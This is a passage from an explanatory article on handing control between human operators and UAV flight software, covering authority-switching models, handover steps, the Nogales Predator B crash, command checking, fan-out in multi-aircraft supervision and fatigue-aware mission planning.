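| Ask, buy time, then software decides | 42.05 | 7.7 |

Asking and waiting indefinitely for an answer scored −277 for the small meeting and far lower for the large one. These scores depend on the researchers' estimates of how quickly people answer and how much delays matter. In a separate test with randomly generated situations, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

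Scerri and colleagues report that the new version ran from June to December 2000 with ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, though it sometimes asked users for input a few minutes earlier than necessary. Users could also forbid actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. A UAV operator might want to forbid the aircraft from descending over a road, even if the calculation favors it.

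This was tried in an office, where delays and mistakes do little harm. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, and a wrong decision wasted some people's afternoon. The calculation also assumed that the user's answer was always correct and considered only one decision at a time.

The warning about time limits applies directly to UAVs, though. A fixed limit worked well when the software's decision was about as good as the person's, but badly when the software's decision was much worse.

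### A threshold for the operator's willingness to step in

A plan that gives the operator 30 seconds to intervene is of little use if the operator rarely does. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) bases the decision partly on how likely the operator is to step in. In its model, either a person or an automatic controller has control at each moment, and both have the same goal.

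The probability in their model is the person's inclination to override the automation. It has nothing to do with the chance of a fault. They write it as p, but r avoids confusion with the fault probability above. Let S be the future cost that the team would save by having the person in control, h the person's cost of switching (mostly attention and effort) and a the automation's cost of switching. While the automation has control, the team has three sensible options:

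| Option | Expected cost, apart from what both have to pay anyway |
|---|---|
| The automation keeps control | S |
| The person overrides without a request from the automation | h + (1 − r) × S |
| The person and the automation agree on a handover | h + a |

An override costs no more than leaving the automation in control if S is at least h ÷ r. It costs no more than an agreed handover if S is at most a ÷ (1 − r). Both can be true only if h ÷ r is no larger than a ÷ (1 − r), which rearranges to

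r ≥ h ÷ (h + a)

With the values in their test, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If r is 0.7, an override is the best option for savings between 0.43 and 0.67. If r is 0.3, it is never the best option. The automation should keep control until the saving reaches 0.5, and the two should then agree on a handover. (The published switching conditions differ here. At a saving of 0.4 they lead to a handover, which costs 0.5 by the same accounting.)

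Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating r by counting overrides. If an operator overrode the automation on 12 of 40 occasions when it had control and had not asked for help, r is 0.3. When r is below the threshold, the designer should alert the operator or make taking over easier. When r stays well above the threshold, the operator may be intervening too often, but might also be overriding often because the automation is bad.

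The threshold helps a designer judge whether to rely on the operator, but it is much less useful to an operator deciding what to do. In the model, a tired operator with a low r needs a larger saving to justify an override, but hitting the mast would do just as much damage when the operator is tired.

*Flip-Team*, a companion paper by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), uses the same formulas but defines the probability as the chance that an attempt to override succeeds, which might be low because of a slow interface. This fits the equations better, because they count h against the person even when control doesn't change hands, which makes sense for a failed attempt but not for an operator who never tried. It also brings the result close to the basic rule, since an override is worthwhile when r × S is at least h, just as an intervention is worthwhile when q × (p × L) is greater than C.

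Banik and Hovakimyan tested the threshold in a simulation of a quadcopter descending to a target altitude. A second automatic controller, which corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, stood in for the human. They fixed r in advance at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

| Who has control | Total cost | Average switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
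| Automation only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Human" only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| "Human" whenever the error is above a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| The proposed switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The proposed rule had a 6% lower cost than the "human" alone and an 11% lower cost than the automation alone. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match its results. Switching at a fixed error limit did worst, which is consistent with Dekker and Woods's criticism of threshold alarms.

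Each simulated descent lasted three seconds, less than the average time NASA's pilots took to send a first command, so a real operator could not have taken part. Banik and Hovakimyan leave tests with people for future work.

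## Choosing how much control to take, and handing it back

An operator who intervenes should usually take only as much control as is needed to remove the danger. The flight software then keeps flying the aircraft, so the operator can still watch the rest of the mission. Smaller interventions also tend to be easier to undo if the warning was false.

One of the smallest interventions is to give the aircraft a fact it lacks. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes drones that search a river for people in the water. A drone that finds someone estimates whether the rescue boat will arrive before another drone could deliver a flotation device. If the boat crew know they will be late, they can correct the arrival time and let the drone decide what to do. An operator who ordered the delivery directly would also have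 to choose a drone that carries the device.

The operator can also answer a prompt from the drone, command a single action or change what the drone may do without approval. Unlike a command, a changed permission affects every later decision it covers. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a drone that normally flies home when its battery runs low. An operator might forbid this while the drone is following a victim, but then has to remember that the drone will no longer return on its own when its battery runs low.

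A shallow intervention fails if it depends on the part that has gone wrong, as holding position does in the mast case. Raising the minimum altitude is just as shallow, but it depends mainly on the height reading, which usually comes from air pressure. The operator's command reaches the aircraft about 25 seconds after the warning, leaving 15 seconds before the aircraft reaches the mast. If the aircraft needs another 40 metres of height to clear the mast, it has to climb at least about 2.7 metres per second.

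A small intervention also fails if it treats only a symptom. Suppose a compass fault keeps turning the UAV east and the operator keeps moving the next waypoint to bring it back. Each correction takes perhaps ten seconds, and the fault undoes it. If the same deviation returns after one correction, the operator should probably take more control while there is still time.

### Hold, limit, route or manual flight

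The ratings in this table follow from how the aircraft and their controls work. They are not experimental results.

| Intervention | Speed | How easily the operator can reverse it | Skill needed | Main risk of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Fast, often one button | Easily, while the battery lasts | Little | The map shows the aircraft standing still while it drifts |
| Change a limit, such as minimum altitude | Fast if the setting is close at hand | Easily, but the operator may forget to | Some knowledge of what else the limit affects | The limit stays in force after the danger has passed |
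| New route | Slower, because someone has to check it | Fairly easily, if the old route is saved and still safe | Knowledge of terrain, airspace and battery use | The new route also changes the planned climbs and descents |
| Manual flight | Immediate once the operator has control, but the handover takes time | With difficulty, because it needs a proper hand-back | Recent practice at flying this aircraft | Two people, or a person and the software, both think they have control |

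A hold is a good first choice for a multirotor drone in open air, because it gives the operator time and commits them to very little. Changing a limit suits a danger that lies in one direction, such as tall trees below. If the danger will still be there in ten minutes, the operator needs a new route. Manual flight makes sense when the software can no longer steer properly but the controls, the link and the readings the operator needs still work.

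A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, because its wings need moving air to hold it up. Its version of a hold is a circle, with a radius of

radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle))

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 71 metres. The aircraft needs a clear space more than 140 metres wide and takes about 22 seconds to go round. If the autopilot doesn't correct for the wind, a 5 m/s wind carries the circle about 110 metres downwind on each lap. On the power-line flight, an operator who orders a hold without checking the map could send the aircraft circling through the wires.

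### A handover step by step

Switching to manual flight requires a handover, which can itself cause an accident. Suppose the aircraft on the power-line flight is drifting off the landing strip during its automatic approach, and the operator wants to take manual control. A colleague is standing there with a radio.

1. Announce it. The operator says "taking manual control", so that the colleague clears the strip and nobody else sends a command.
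2. Confirm who has control. The operator checks the mode on the screen, and the colleague repeats the message. If there are two control stations, both people have to agree on which one is live and which one is about to be.
3. Match the control settings. The autopilot is using 55% throttle, but the operator's lever is at idle. The operator moves it to 55% before switching, or the engine will drop to idle at the moment of transfer.
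4. Act. The operator switches to manual and makes one small correction towards the strip.
5. Check the effect. The aircraft should bank the right way, and its speed, height and engine readings should stay normal. If they don't, the operator has to find out whether the command arrived before making a bigger one.

Together these steps might take five to ten seconds. An operator in a hurry will be tempted to skip the third, because it seems not to matter until the switch.

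### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, at about 3.50 am, a Predator B on border patrol crashed about ten nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona. The aircraft, which had a 66-foot wingspan, came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was injured. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) traces the crash to a handover between two consoles in the same ground station.

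US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operated the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The pilot flew from the first console while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second. The consoles looked nearly identical, but one lever had a different function on each.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
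|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle. That position was harmless while the console ran the camera, but it would stop the engine once the console took over the aircraft. The checklist therefore required the pilot to move the lever forward before switching control of the aircraft to that console.

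When the first console froze, the pilot phoned an instructor in another building. He then moved to the second console and switched control without using the checklist or matching the levers. The fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The second console's main display wasn't showing engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need it. A lower display listed faults, but not in order of urgency, and every fault sounded the same tone. He couldn't easily tell whether the second console had frozen too.

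As a contingency action, the pilot then sent the aircraft to its lost-link route, a loop of preset points that it would fly by itself until the ground station regained contact. The aircraft started the loop but had no engine power, so it kept sinking until the terrain blocked the radio link. It could not reopen its own fuel valve. On battery power it had also shut down its satellite link and its transponder, which reports position and height to air traffic control.

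The second console was working normally. According to the NTSB, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The lost-link route could deal with a broken connection, but it could not supply the fuel this aircraft needed.

The official probable cause was that the pilot did not use the checklist and that the instructor required by CBP's approval was not in the ground station. That is fair, but I would put at least as much weight on the lever, which should not sit by default in the position that stops the engine on the backup console. The same thing had happened in 2004 to a similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard, though its crew restarted the engine. The console had also frozen nine times in three months, including twice on the day of the crash before take-off, and staff had got used to restarting it.

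After the crash, designers proposed a lock that would block a transfer while the levers were set differently. The NTSB couldn't assess it because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. A lock like this would probably have prevented the crash, but it needs to show the pilot which lever is wrong. It also needs to work when the first console has frozen and can't send its settings. Otherwise, the lock could stop the pilot from transferring control away from the frozen console.

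### When the operator and the software disagree

At Nogales only one console had control at a time. A different problem arises when a person and the software both steer. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) gives the example of an autopilot and an operator trying to move a UAV in different directions at once.

Suppose the operator steers left to avoid a crane while the autopilot is still steering to hold the old track. If the aircraft adds the two commands, 15 degrees of left bank from the operator and 15 degrees of right bank from the autopilot cancel out. The operator sees no response and pushes harder, to 30 degrees. If the autopilot then disconnects, the aircraft suddenly gets the full 30 degrees. Letting only one of them control the bank angle at a time avoids this.

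Mercier and colleagues define a conflict more broadly, as a mismatch in some resource between the plan and what is happening. A resource can be a physical object, energy, information, a permission or a task. Each one carries a record of who or what produced it, so the software can trace a conflict to its source. They name four possible sources: the operator, the software agent, the outside world and the procedures. Their table covers the combinations, and these are some of them with examples from UAV flight.

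| What disrupts the plan | What it conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Another order from an operator | One person orders a climb and another orders a landing |
| Operator | The software's plan | The operator sends the aircraft left while the software is following a route to the right |
| Operator | The outside world | The operator orders a climb that the aircraft is too heavy to make |
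| Operator | Procedures | The operator switches consoles without matching the levers |
| Software | The operator's actions | Collision avoidance turns the aircraft while the operator is steering |
| Outside world | The operator's actions | Fog closes the landing strip the operator has chosen |

The software would compare the expected result of each task with the actual result and predict conflicts. A separate function would then reassign the disputed resource or have the planner replan. In the crane example, it could give the bank angle to the operator and plan a route from wherever the aircraft ends up.

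This is harder than the table suggests, because the software has to guess what the operator wants from the operator's inputs alone. A left turn could mean "avoid the crane" or "go back and photograph that tower again", and the best new route differs for each. Mercier and colleagues planned to test their ideas with small ground vehicles that look for fires, but the 2008 paper reports no experiment. They also complain that most earlier designs accepted the operator's inputs without evaluating them, even though operators make mistakes.

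### Treating commands as requests

In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (July 2026), Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues propose that a UAV should treat a person's command as a request and check it before acting on it. Their model is for small drones that are commanded by voice, gesture or on-screen button.

The operator first pairs with one drone. It turns to face the operator and confirms the pairing. From then on, "right" means the operator's right, so the drone moves to its own left. Each command goes through the same process:

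- The software interprets the command and rejects it if it isn't confident enough about what the person meant.
- It plans a small movement, for example at most 1 metre sideways or 0.5 metres up or down.
- It checks the planned path against the terrain, other drones, geofences and limits on speed and turning.
- If the path is unsafe, it shortens the movement until it is safe. If no safe version exists, it refuses.
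- It keeps checking during the movement. If it detects or predicts a violation, the drone stops in an emergency hold, then returns to its starting point when it safely can.

If a person says "go right" and a slope leaves only 0.6 metres of safe space, the drone moves 0.6 metres. Each move must also stay within a set distance of its starting point, which is 5 metres in the paper's example. But the starting point resets with every command, so ten commands could still take the drone 10 metres. The terrain and separation checks are therefore the main limits on a longer series of moves.

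Nelson and colleagues built a laboratory prototype with a simple simulated drone and ran small tests in which they introduced obstacles while the drone was moving. They report that the system could stop or shorten an unsafe movement, but give no success rates. They tested gestures only at close range in ideal conditions, and the prototype recognised turn commands but did not carry them out. They acknowledge that the model doesn't yet account for wind, satellite-positioning drift or link delay.

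There is a good case for checking commands automatically, because people press the wrong button, misjudge distances and confuse the drone's left with their own. An automated check can catch these mistakes faster than a colleague could. The same applies to larger aircraft. At Nogales, a software prompt to confirm closing the fuel valve in flight might have saved the Predator B.

A check can also block the right command, and is most likely to do so when the operator most needs to intervene. In the mast case, the operator may see on camera that the mast is to the left and order a move to the right. If the position estimate is wrong, the software may place the mast on the right and reject the command. Nelson and colleagues' model also restricts or rejects movements when confidence in the position estimate is low. If a low-confidence warning prompted the operator to intervene, the software could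 therefore reject the operator's command for the same reason.

Suppose operators send 1,000 routine commands, 20 of them dangerous. A check that stops 95% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the good ones prevents 19 mistakes and blocks about 10 good commands, which the operator can usually just repeat or rephrase. Now suppose operators send 100 commands during position faults, 10 of them dangerous, and the check stops 30% of the good ones because its map is wrong. It may still catch 9 mistakes, but it blocks 27 good commands, some of them urgent.

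It seems best to make the check strict only when its evidence doesn't depend on the suspected fault. For example, few situations call for cutting the fuel in mid-air, regardless of the position estimate. When the operator and the software disagree about an obstacle, the software could show its reason and let the operator confirm the command with a second, deliberate action. The time budget has to include this step, which adds perhaps two or three seconds. It would also let some mistakes through, because an operator who has mixed up left and right may confirm the wrong direction.

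### Giving control back

The operator should hand control back when the software can fly safely again, which may be later than when the danger passes, because a sensor that failed once may fail again. The aircraft also has to be in a state the autopilot can accept, for example not flying too slowly or banked too steeply, and the plan has to suit the new conditions.

It is easy to forget to change the route before handing back control. If an operator steers around a crane and returns control without changing the route, the autopilot may turn straight back towards the old track and the crane. Before handing back control, the operator also needs to remove temporary limits and check that the battery can still cover the rest of the mission.

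The steps are then much the same as for taking over. The operator announces the hand-back, checks the autopilot's target waypoint, height and speed, and switches control. The screen should show that the autopilot has control. The operator should still watch the first turn, because the autopilot can be on but following the wrong target.

Software that decides when to request or return control must also avoid switching back and forth. Suppose it gives control to the operator when the position uncertainty is above 5 metres and takes it back at 5 metres or less. Small changes around 5 metres would then switch control repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one threshold to leave a mode and a different one to return to it. In this example, the software would wait until the uncertainty falls below 3 metres before resuming control.

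| Time | Position uncertainty | Control with one threshold (5 m) | Control with two thresholds (5 m and 3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.6 m | Software | Software |
| 10 s | 5.2 m | Operator | Operator |
| 20 s | 4.8 m | Software | Operator |
| 30 s | 5.1 m | Operator | Operator |
| 40 s | 4.7 m | Software | Operator |
| 50 s | 5.3 m | Operator | Operator |
| 60 s | 4.2 m | Software | Operator |
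| 70 s | 3.4 m | Software | Operator |
| 80 s | 2.8 m | Software | Software |

Control switches six times in 80 seconds with one threshold, but only twice with two thresholds. With one threshold, an operator who needs 15 seconds to understand the situation would lose control each time before being ready to use it.

A drawback of the gap is that if the uncertainty settles at 4 metres, the operator has to keep flying, even though the software was allowed to fly at 4.6 metres before the operator took over. A narrower gap returns control sooner but allows more switching. A minimum time between switches would also reduce switching, as long as the operator can still take control immediately in an emergency.

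Saviolo, Mao and Loianno (2025), in *HUNT*, use separate thresholds to switch a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter between searching for a target and following it. The quadcopter estimates the target's relative position and motion, measures the uncertainty of each part of the estimate as a variance, and adds the variances together. It starts following when the total falls to a low threshold and returns to searching only when the total rises above a higher one.

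The quadcopter can also turn slightly towards a possible target while it keeps searching, before the evidence is strong enough for it to switch modes. At each switch, the software restarts its estimator and controller with settings for the new mode, which serves a similar purpose to matching the levers in a handover.

Saviolo and colleagues flew three complete outdoor missions, in which the quadcopter found and followed a wrecked car, a mannequin on a moving vehicle and a mannequin in a forest. It reached 11.4 metres per second in the second mission. They don't give the threshold values or compare the design with a single threshold, so the flights show that the design can work but not how much it helps. Both modes are automatic, and a person takes much longer to get ready than software does, so switching between a person and an autopilot probably needs a wider gap between the thresholds.

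### Proposed US rules without manual flight

Some future operators may not have the option of manual flight. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) lists package delivery, farming and aerial surveying among the uses. The rules would cover flights up to 400 feet above the ground by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including payload (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025).

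A "flight coordinator" would supervise these flights. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not control the aircraft directly. The proposal calls this "simplified user interaction". A coordinator might be able to order a hold, a landing or a new destination, but would have no stick for flying the aircraft manually.

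The FAA argues that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and will keep shrinking. In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, it says the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". It therefore doesn't think the people supervising these flights should need a pilot's certificate.

Industry groups and many operators object that the proposed Part 108 effectively rules out traditional manual control. DLA Piper reports that it would also end new waivers under the existing rules, Part 107. Some operators use these waivers to fly beyond their line of sight, so a company that relies on pilots who can take over could lose its current way of getting approval. A September article on DroneXL (2025) suggests keeping most of Part 108 but adding a category for low-risk flights that a certificated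 pilot flies by hand or along a simple programmed route. It says that for these flights "there must always be a pilot in the loop".

The FAA has a point that manual control can do little in many emergencies. Some are over before a pilot can respond, and a coordinator without manual controls can't leave a lever in the wrong position. High-level commands may also suffice more often than the critics suggest. After the first Amazon drone hit the crane, an order to ground the others would have prevented the second collision.

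A high-level command works only if the automation can carry it out. When the position estimate is wrong, "hold" and "return home" can both make matters worse, while a skilled pilot with a working camera might still land the aircraft. Removing manual control is reasonable if the manufacturer can show that the aircraft handles such failures by itself. It is harder to defend if the safety case still relies on a person taking over.

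As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not published the final rule, which may differ from the proposal. The FAA asked for more comments in January 2026, but only on which aircraft must give way and how they make themselves visible to each other electronically. AVweb reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

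## Supervising several aircraft at once

When an operator supervises one UAV, an eight-second camera check takes time only from that aircraft. With five UAVs, the other four fly unwatched during the check, and any of them may start to need help. The number of aircraft one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each can manage alone and how much attention it needs when it can't.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

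Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore an aircraft before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level, including the time to work out what is wrong. Researchers studying ground robots combined the two into a measure called fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

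Suppose each UAV in an inspection fleet can fly unattended for 180 seconds, then needs the operator for 30 seconds. While one UAV flies unattended, the operator has time to attend to six others. The fan-out, which includes the first UAV, is therefore 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7.

Seven aircraft would take up all of this operator's time, leaving none for a radio call. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four aircraft would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would do so 71% of the time, so four is a more realistic number.

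The formula also assumes that the aircraft are alike and have unrelated problems. If a thunderstorm reaches all seven UAVs at once and each needs 30 seconds of attention, the last one waits three minutes. One command to the whole fleet, such as an order to land, would be much faster.

Designers can raise the fan-out by making aircraft more independent or by shortening each interaction. With *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the operator writes one sentence about what to look for, and software plans the routes for up to five drones. The operator doesn't have to set waypoints for each drone, but still has to look at the pictures the drones send back.

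### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell argue that fan-out overestimates how many aircraft one operator can supervise because it leaves out waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so an aircraft may have to wait while the operator helps another. It may also wait because a heavy workload or boredom has caused the operator to miss that it needs help or lose track of what it is doing.

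Their revised formula, as printed, is

FO = NT ÷ (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

where WT = Σ WTQ + Σ WTSA

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. WTQ is time spent in the queue, and WTSA is time spent waiting because the operator has lost situation awareness, or understanding of what is happening. Each Σ means the sum of all waits of that kind. WTI is the time an aircraft waits while the operator works on its problem. It is in brackets because IT already includes it, not to show multiplication.

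If each UAV in the inspection fleet also waits 30 seconds for the operator's attention, the predicted fan-out falls from seven aircraft to 180 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 4.

The formula counts a second of waiting the same as a second of the operator's work. That seems fair when the operator hasn't noticed a problem, because nobody benefits from the lost time. In a queue, though, the operator is busy helping another aircraft. Waiting time in the queue also depends on fleet size, so a 30-second wait measured with four aircraft would probably be longer with seven. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit on how many aircraft a person could control, and don't claim that it is an exact prediction.

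Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft but none of whom had operated UAVs professionally. Each person supervised four simulated UAVs attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the person changed their plans when targets or threats changed. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven of these changes and one with 13. The researchers divided the participants among four levels of automated help, with three people at each level.

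| Type of wait | How the software recorded it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | From selecting the aircraft to sending it a solution | 81.5 s |
| In the queue | While the operator finished with one aircraft before moving straight to the next | 35.0 s |
| Loss of awareness | While an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 s |

The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these waiting times are not a guide to real flights, but their relative sizes are more useful. Loss of awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

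In the busier session, including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The smallest drop was in the group whose aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Those operators had less to do, but they still failed to notice some problems.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had three people. The software also couldn't distinguish operators who had missed a problem from those who had seen it and were thinking about it, so it may have overestimated the loss of awareness. If the general pattern is right, though, showing clearly which aircraft needs help may save more time than making each command faster to enter.

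Displays often make it difficult to supervise several aircraft. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points out that many stations split the information among separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. The operator has to combine these mentally and work out which way each drone is facing. The operator must do this again when switching to another aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how much of the interaction time it took.

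### Choosing which aircraft to help first

When two aircraft need help at once, the operator could start with the one that has the earliest deadline, the one with the largest expected loss, or the one where each second of attention prevents the most loss. These rules can lead to different choices.

Suppose a red alert and a loud tone signal that aircraft A's engine has failed over farmland. The aircraft is already gliding towards a preset field, and the operator can at best find a slightly better one. At the same moment, a small yellow message warns of a crane near aircraft B's route. The operator only has to raise B's minimum altitude. The figures below are assumed.

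| | A: engine failure | B: crane near the route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious loss without help | 60% | 30% |
| Size of the loss | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that help in time prevents it | 30% | 90% |
| Expected loss without help | 60 | 30 |
| Expected loss that help prevents | 18 | 27 |
| Attention needed | 60 s | 15 s |
| Loss prevented per second of attention | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Time left to finish helping | 120 s | 40 s |

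If the operator helps A first, B's time runs out. The expected loss is 42 for A and 30 for B, or 72 in total. Helping B first takes 15 seconds, and the operator finishes the work on A after 75 seconds, well within A's limit. The expected loss is then 42 for A and 3 for B, or 45 in total. The operator should help B first, even though A has the louder alarm and the larger expected loss.

Ordering requests by deadline gives the right answer here, but it can waste time on trivial ones. Suppose aircraft C sends a query about whether to retake a blurred photograph. The operator has 35 seconds to answer and needs 30 to compare the pictures, but answering would prevent a loss of only 2. Helping C first would leave too little time for B.

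Ranking aircraft by loss prevented per second can also give the wrong order, because it ignores deadlines. If B had five minutes left and A had 70 seconds, this rule would still put B first, and help for A would come five seconds too late. Helping A first would leave enough time for both.

If there is time to help every aircraft, the operator can take the requests in order of deadline. If there isn't, the operator should usually drop the requests where each second of attention prevents the least loss. With two or three requests, software could compare every possible order. It could also look for quick ways to gain time. A hold command that takes three seconds to send may give an aircraft several minutes, if it has enough battery and a safe place to wait.

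Operators can't be expected to do these calculations during a flight. In the simulation by Monk and colleagues, pilots with two conflicts usually started with the aircraft they had already selected, regardless of urgency. A display that lists the aircraft in a suggested order and shows the time left for each would help.

People may still use such advice badly. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people who got scheduling recommendations became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule. When the display didn't show uncertainty, people also tended to treat all probabilities alike. In the A and B case, an operator who did this would overlook that help is three times as likely to work for B.

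*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* reported better results with software that learned from human operators and suggested what to do next. The advice improved performance in simulated search and rescue without an apparent increase in mental workload. Participants thought it would let them manage more drones, but this is their opinion, not a measured capacity.

Operators can sometimes avoid having two aircraft need attention at the same time. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, they could ask to postpone an attack when such an overlap was due. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment had no chance. An inspection company has more freedom and could stagger its launches.

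### Supervising fifteen aircraft but controlling three

The number of aircraft one person can handle depends heavily on whether they are supervising or controlling them. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) conclude that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 UAVs but control no more than three. They base these limits on their own series of small studies with experienced military operators.

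Porat and colleagues studied five operators who checked the health of UAVs but did not run their missions. The operators began with five UAVs and a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. After the team added colour-coded warnings and put all the aircraft on one screen, the operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. They could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft when the map showed a single status icon for each one.

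Adding graphs of past readings made the source of a fault much easier to find, and operators found it in less than five minutes in 95% of cases. But they could supervise only about 10 aircraft, because they spent more time investigating. A display that helps people understand problems can therefore reduce the number of aircraft they watch, though this may be worthwhile. The same five people tested each version in turn, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

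Controlling the UAVs meant directing the aircraft and their cameras to carry out a mission. Ten operators each tried to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three UAVs, and seven gave up before the end. In another study, single operators managed three UAVs much better when they had extra tools and all the aircraft were watching one building. The limit of three is therefore on the high side if each aircraft has a different job. With four UAVs, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

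Porat and colleagues also compared these single operators with teams that had one person per aircraft.

| | One operator, two UAVs | Team of two, two UAVs | One operator, three UAVs | Team of three, three UAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed as they left | 3% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 5% | 15% | 8% | 25% |
| Time for the mission to settle down | 2 min | 10 min | 3.5 min | 13 min |

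A single operator did about as well as the team with two aircraft, but the team did significantly better overall with three, although its members often reported the same vehicle and took much longer to get organised. A team of four with four aircraft was also ineffective because it spent so much time talking. Only the single operators had the extra tools, so teams might do better with tools for sharing their work.

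Porat and colleagues conclude that one operator does better than a team when the cameras cover overlapping areas, but worse when the video feeds are unrelated. That makes sense, because a person watching one building from three sides has only one situation to understand. However, the UAV comparisons they describe all involved guarding a building, so none tested unrelated feeds directly.

Dividing the work by task can also help. In a study with slow ground vehicles, three people missed 5% of the hazards along a fence when they each steered one vehicle while looking for hazards, and 3% when they only watched the cameras of five vehicles. A drone company might similarly have one person check aircraft health across the fleet while others handle the missions.

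Automation also changes these limits. Porat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people controlled four or five vehicles when the automation needed their approval, and eight to twelve when it acted unless they objected. Porat and colleagues also cite an analysis of a similar urban mission in which a fifth UAV added almost nothing to the area covered, so more aircraft may not be worth having.

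### A flight plan that allows for a tired operator

A planner can also account for the operator's workload and fatigue before launch. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, model a UAV that photographs up to six points on a road network. The aircraft flies itself while the operator aims the camera. If a picture is bad, the UAV circles and the operator tries again. At three of the points, the operator also chooses the next road.

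The model is a Markov decision process, which describes a mission as a series of situations. In each one, the planner can choose an action, and chance then affects what happens next. Software searches for the choices that give the lowest expected time or fuel use. Feng and colleagues treat the operator's performance as part of the chance:

- The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability.
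- In one set of figures, a picture is good 90% of the time under low workload and 80% of the time under high workload.
- After 10 pictures, fatigue multiplies both of these chances by 0.7.
- Each extra circle takes 10 units of time, and flying one stretch of road takes 60.

A fresh operator gets a good picture 85% of the time on average and so needs 1.18 attempts (1 ÷ 0.85). A tired operator gets one 59.5% of the time and needs 1.68. Fatigue therefore adds about five units of time at each point, which is small compared with the flying time. Feng and colleagues also suggest that fatigue matters less than the operator's basic accuracy.

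Even a small delay can change the best plan if there is a time limit. For a mission with three points, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units but enters a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding those zones completely takes at least 1,040 units, which only just fits a limit of 1,050. With an operator who tires sooner, the safe route might take too long, and the planner would then have to accept some risk of entering a zone or leave out a point.

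The operator's choice of road had a larger effect. In one example, the best plan for a cautious operator used eight units of fuel and avoided the restricted zones. For an operator who tended to choose more dangerous roads, the best plan used five units but passed through a restricted zone.

A planner may not know which road the operator will choose, so in a second version of the model, the software plans for the worst choices the operator could make. Feng and colleagues added a chance that the operator leaves the choice to the software, because the worst possible operator would otherwise send the UAV round the same loop forever.

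The figures are invented, but they follow trends in research on people. Feng and colleagues cite one study in which responses began to decline after three minutes of monitoring and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial rate. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues present the model again in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) and note that it assumes reliable communication between the operator and the UAV.

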